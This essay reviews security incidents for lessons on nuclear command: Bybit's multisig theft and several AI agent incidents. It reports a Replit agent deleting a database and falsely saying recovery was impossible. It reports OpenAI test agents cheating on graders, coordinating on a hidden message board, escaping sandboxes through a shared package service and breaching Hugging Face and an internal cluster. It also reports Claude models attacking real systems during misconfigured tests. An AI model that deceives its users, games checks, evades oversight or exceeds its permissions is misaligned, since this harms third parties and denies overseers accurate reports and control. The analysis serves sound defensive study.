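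The agent's false answer about recovery matters more than its explanation that it had "panicked", which news reports emphasized. A model's account of its own actions, written afterwards on request, is poor evidence of why it acted. A user who believed the false answer would have lost the data for good. Without signed receipts, an officer who asked a routing agent whether an order to cancel had arrived would be in a similar position.

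The public evidence on this case is mostly Lemkin's screenshots and Replit's confirmation, with no independent review. The damage was small and temporary, but it happened without an attacker, and the agent had been doing useful work for the same user shortly before.

### Agents that left their tests

A year later, in July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a test of hacking skill and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a build-up of about two months. The agents were working in sandboxes without internet access, and most had no approved way to contact each other. But all the sandboxes could reach an internal service that supplied software packages and was connected to the internet.

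In May, agents in training began leaving notes for each other on the package service, and one found a way to reach the internet through it. An OpenAI team saw some of this in late May, but the people who handled an outage of the service in early July did not learn how significant it was. These responders removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the service and allowed testing to resume. By 8 July, the agents had a new message board. Within days, they had found credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet and used them, along with previously unknown software flaws, to take over some of Hugging Face's servers.

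The agents were trying to cheat. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, but continued because they wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found it. The main cause was that agents had impossible tasks and a great deal of computing time to work on them. This makes the earlier example of a routing agent that cannot restore a link look less contrived.

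An agent had stopped before running code on Hugging Face's systems, after noting in its written reasoning that this was outside the task. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the post as authorisation and went ahead. The second agent had no authority over anyone, and a launch crew would have asked for a code before acting. Other agents that read the board refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data, so even copies of the same model behaved differently.

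The agents also attacked OpenAI and gained administrator access to a research cluster. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in a separate test the same day, another model found signing-key material left over from earlier agents' activity and used it to create a new administrator credential, an attack similar to the Microsoft theft. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) reports that the agents were targeting the automated systems that scored them but did not change the records those systems used.

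OpenAI had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but had not switched them on for these tests. With the benefit of hindsight, it estimates that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In a later test, adding the instructions and software that normally come with the public product reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold, so the incident is weak evidence of how often that product would do this.

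OpenAI has since isolated its sandboxes more strictly and now requires reasoning monitors whenever its more capable models use tools in training or testing. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This default is sensible for a laboratory but would not work for an agent that routes launch messages, because a missile from Russia would arrive in about 30 minutes and pausing the agent could itself stop a genuine order.

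After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests run with the security company Irregular. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was live because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The models therefore reached those systems without escaping from anything.

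The three models involved behaved differently as evidence mounted that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised this in all four of its runs but carried on, extracting credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it in the hour or so before the registry's security removed it. The model had correctly reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then decided that the environment was staged, partly because the date was 2026. An unreleased research model broke into one company, concluded that the target was real and stopped.

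Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than to misaligned behaviour, and the models had been told something false. That defence is fair, but it offers little reassurance about nuclear command. The models did harm because they took the real world for a test, whereas the usual worry is that a model behaves well because it suspects a test. Armed forces run exercises constantly, often on the same equipment they would use in a war. An agent that carried an exercise's assumptions into live operations, or the reverse, could follow its instructions and still be wrong about the most important facts.

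In a smaller case in May 2026, thousands of OpenAI agents posted about 18,000 messages on a wiki run by German programmers, though they only had permission to read it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*. OpenAI reported another smaller case, in which a test run by the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-5.6 Sol reusing an access token that another laboratory's agent had left in public view.

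### The European Commission's response

OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the European Commission, the EU's executive, before they disclosed the incidents publicly, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Commission officials at first replied with general remarks that developers need to monitor their models. The Commission has had new powers over AI providers under the EU's AI Act since August 2026. In September it was looking into the German wiki, and in October it asked both companies for information about the break-ins.

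Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, published on 4 December, reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly within the month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Fines could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

The Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and both sets of agents were in internal tests. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during that research. If it cannot, the law will apply least to unreleased models running without their usual safeguards, the conditions in which these agents did their damage. The Act also excludes AI used exclusively for military purposes, so the outcome will not bind a defence ministry,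 though it may affect how carefully the ministry's suppliers test their models.

### Several signatures on an altered transaction

On 21 February 2025 thieves stole about $1.5 billion from a "cold" wallet, which the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit kept offline for safety. The theft happened during a routine transfer of some of the money to a wallet connected to the internet. Bybit's rules required at least three people to sign the transfer (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025, *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*), and the signatures that approved the theft were all genuine.

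The signers used a web page run by an outside supplier, Safe{Wallet}. According to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, attackers had deceived one of Safe{Wallet}'s developers earlier that month. The attackers altered the code behind the page so that the page displayed the expected transfer but sent a different transaction for signature. The signers approved a change that, according to NUS FinTech Lab, handed the attackers control of the wallet. Finance Magnates' *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* reports that someone removed the altered code two minutes after the theft. The FBI attributed the attack to North Korea.

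The signers did not provide independent checks, because they all saw the same altered page. Keeping the wallet offline did not help either, because the attackers tricked its owners into using the keys for them. A force that guards its launch codes carefully is exposed in the same way if one supplier provides the screens on which officers see what they are approving.

The usual remedy is a separate display that shows the exact transaction, and Bybit already had something like it. Its chief executive, Ben Zhou, signed with a hardware device that had its own screen. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* reports Zhou's statement that every signer saw correct details on the web page, and that he did not check the details on the device before signing. The device had received the altered transaction, so checking its screen might have exposed the theft. However, such a screen may show a complicated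 transaction only as a string of characters that few people could interpret and that would take unusual patience to check.

A second screen protects independent approvers only if they can understand it at a glance and cannot approve without using it. For instance, equipment could require each approver to type in the destination shown on the second screen, so that anyone who looked only at a falsified web page would enter the wrong one.

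Bybit could have anticipated this kind of attack. In October 2024, thieves took about $50 million from the firm Radiant Capital after compromising several developers' devices and making the same kind of wallet page display legitimate data. Four months later, thieves used the same method to take nearly 30 times as much from Bybit.

Check Point Research concluded that multiple signatures are no longer a guarantee if an attacker can compromise the signers. They never were a guarantee, but they did make the Bybit theft harder. A thief with one employee's key could not have emptied the wallet, so the attackers had to break into a supplier, write code aimed at Bybit and wait for a suitable transfer. A government could do this with modest difficulty, but it would be much harder for a criminal.

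### Which safeguard each event tested

| Event | Safeguard | Why it did not hold | Who noticed, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2023 | Signed tokens, with limits on the key's life and scope | Staff had stopped replacing keys, and mail servers accepted the wrong kind | A customer, about a month after the first access |
| Drift, 2025 | Tokens that identify a trusted program | The thieves had the real tokens | Salesloft, 12 days after the exports began |
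| Replit, 2025 | Written instructions to the agent | Nothing enforced them | The user, after the deletion |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Isolation from the internet and from other agents | All the sandboxes shared a service that was online | Hugging Face within about five days; OpenAI three days later |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Isolation from the internet | Nobody had checked that it was in place | Anthropic, up to three months later |
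| Bybit, 2025 | At least three signatures | Every signer relied on one altered page | Bybit, after the money had gone |

In every incident in the table, the encryption and signatures worked correctly, including when thieves used them. The weak points were a replacement schedule, a supplier's code account, a shared service and a web page, which a review of launch security might treat as outside its scope.

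The last column is the most discouraging for nuclear command. The breaches went on for days or months before anyone understood them, except at Replit, where the user was watching, and Bybit, where the loss was obvious. Detecting a breach in five days is good by the standards of company security but too slow to stop a false launch order, which crews could carry out within minutes. It could still catch an intruder who spends months preparing such an order, as the Drift thieves spent months preparing their theft.

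The repairs also depended on being able to shut systems down or pause work. Salesloft took its product offline, OpenAI paused some of its training, and Anthropic suspended all its hacking tests on the day it found the first signs of a problem. A nuclear force cannot switch off its communications for two weeks while investigators look for the cause. It would need a simpler backup system and crews who regularly practise using it.

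Several of the repairs transfer well because the protections no longer depend on people remembering them. Microsoft's keys now change automatically, and Replit's agent works on a separate database whether or not the user asks for a freeze.

### Safeguards that worked quietly

Incident reports don't reveal a safeguard's failure rate, because the attempts it stops rarely make the news. If 100 thefts using stolen tokens become public in a year, they could come from 200 attempts against a safeguard that fails half the time, or from a million attempts against one that fails once in 10,000.

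Anthropic's review is a rare exception because it gives the number of runs that staff examined. Of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, six involved a break-in, or about one in 23,500. This rate is hard to use because four of the six break-ins came from one scenario with the same fault, so they are hardly separate events, and because Anthropic does not give the number of runs in which the connection was live. If it was live in only 600 runs, for example, the rate in those runs would be one in 100.

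Some defences worked in these incidents. The hackers who had Drift's tokens also read a few Google email accounts, but least privilege limited the loss. Larsen and colleagues explain that the hackers could reach only the accounts that customers had specifically connected to Drift, and no others at the same companies. The public registry removed Mythos 5's malicious package within about an hour without knowing that an AI had written it. Anthropic ran its tests on equipment with no access to its sensitive internal systems, so the models that broke into other organisations could not reach those systems.

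Undetected failures distort the picture in the other direction because they are missing from the record. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed that Claude had been in their systems. Most victims of the Microsoft theft learned of it from Microsoft, which had learned of it from the State Department. State had paid extra for the log that revealed the theft. If it had bought the cheaper licence, the hackers might have kept reading email for much longer.

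Disclosure depends on whether developers and military services search their own records. Anthropic started its review only because OpenAI had gone public, and has urged other developers to do the same. Developers that never search have nothing to report, and a military service will probably classify anything it finds.
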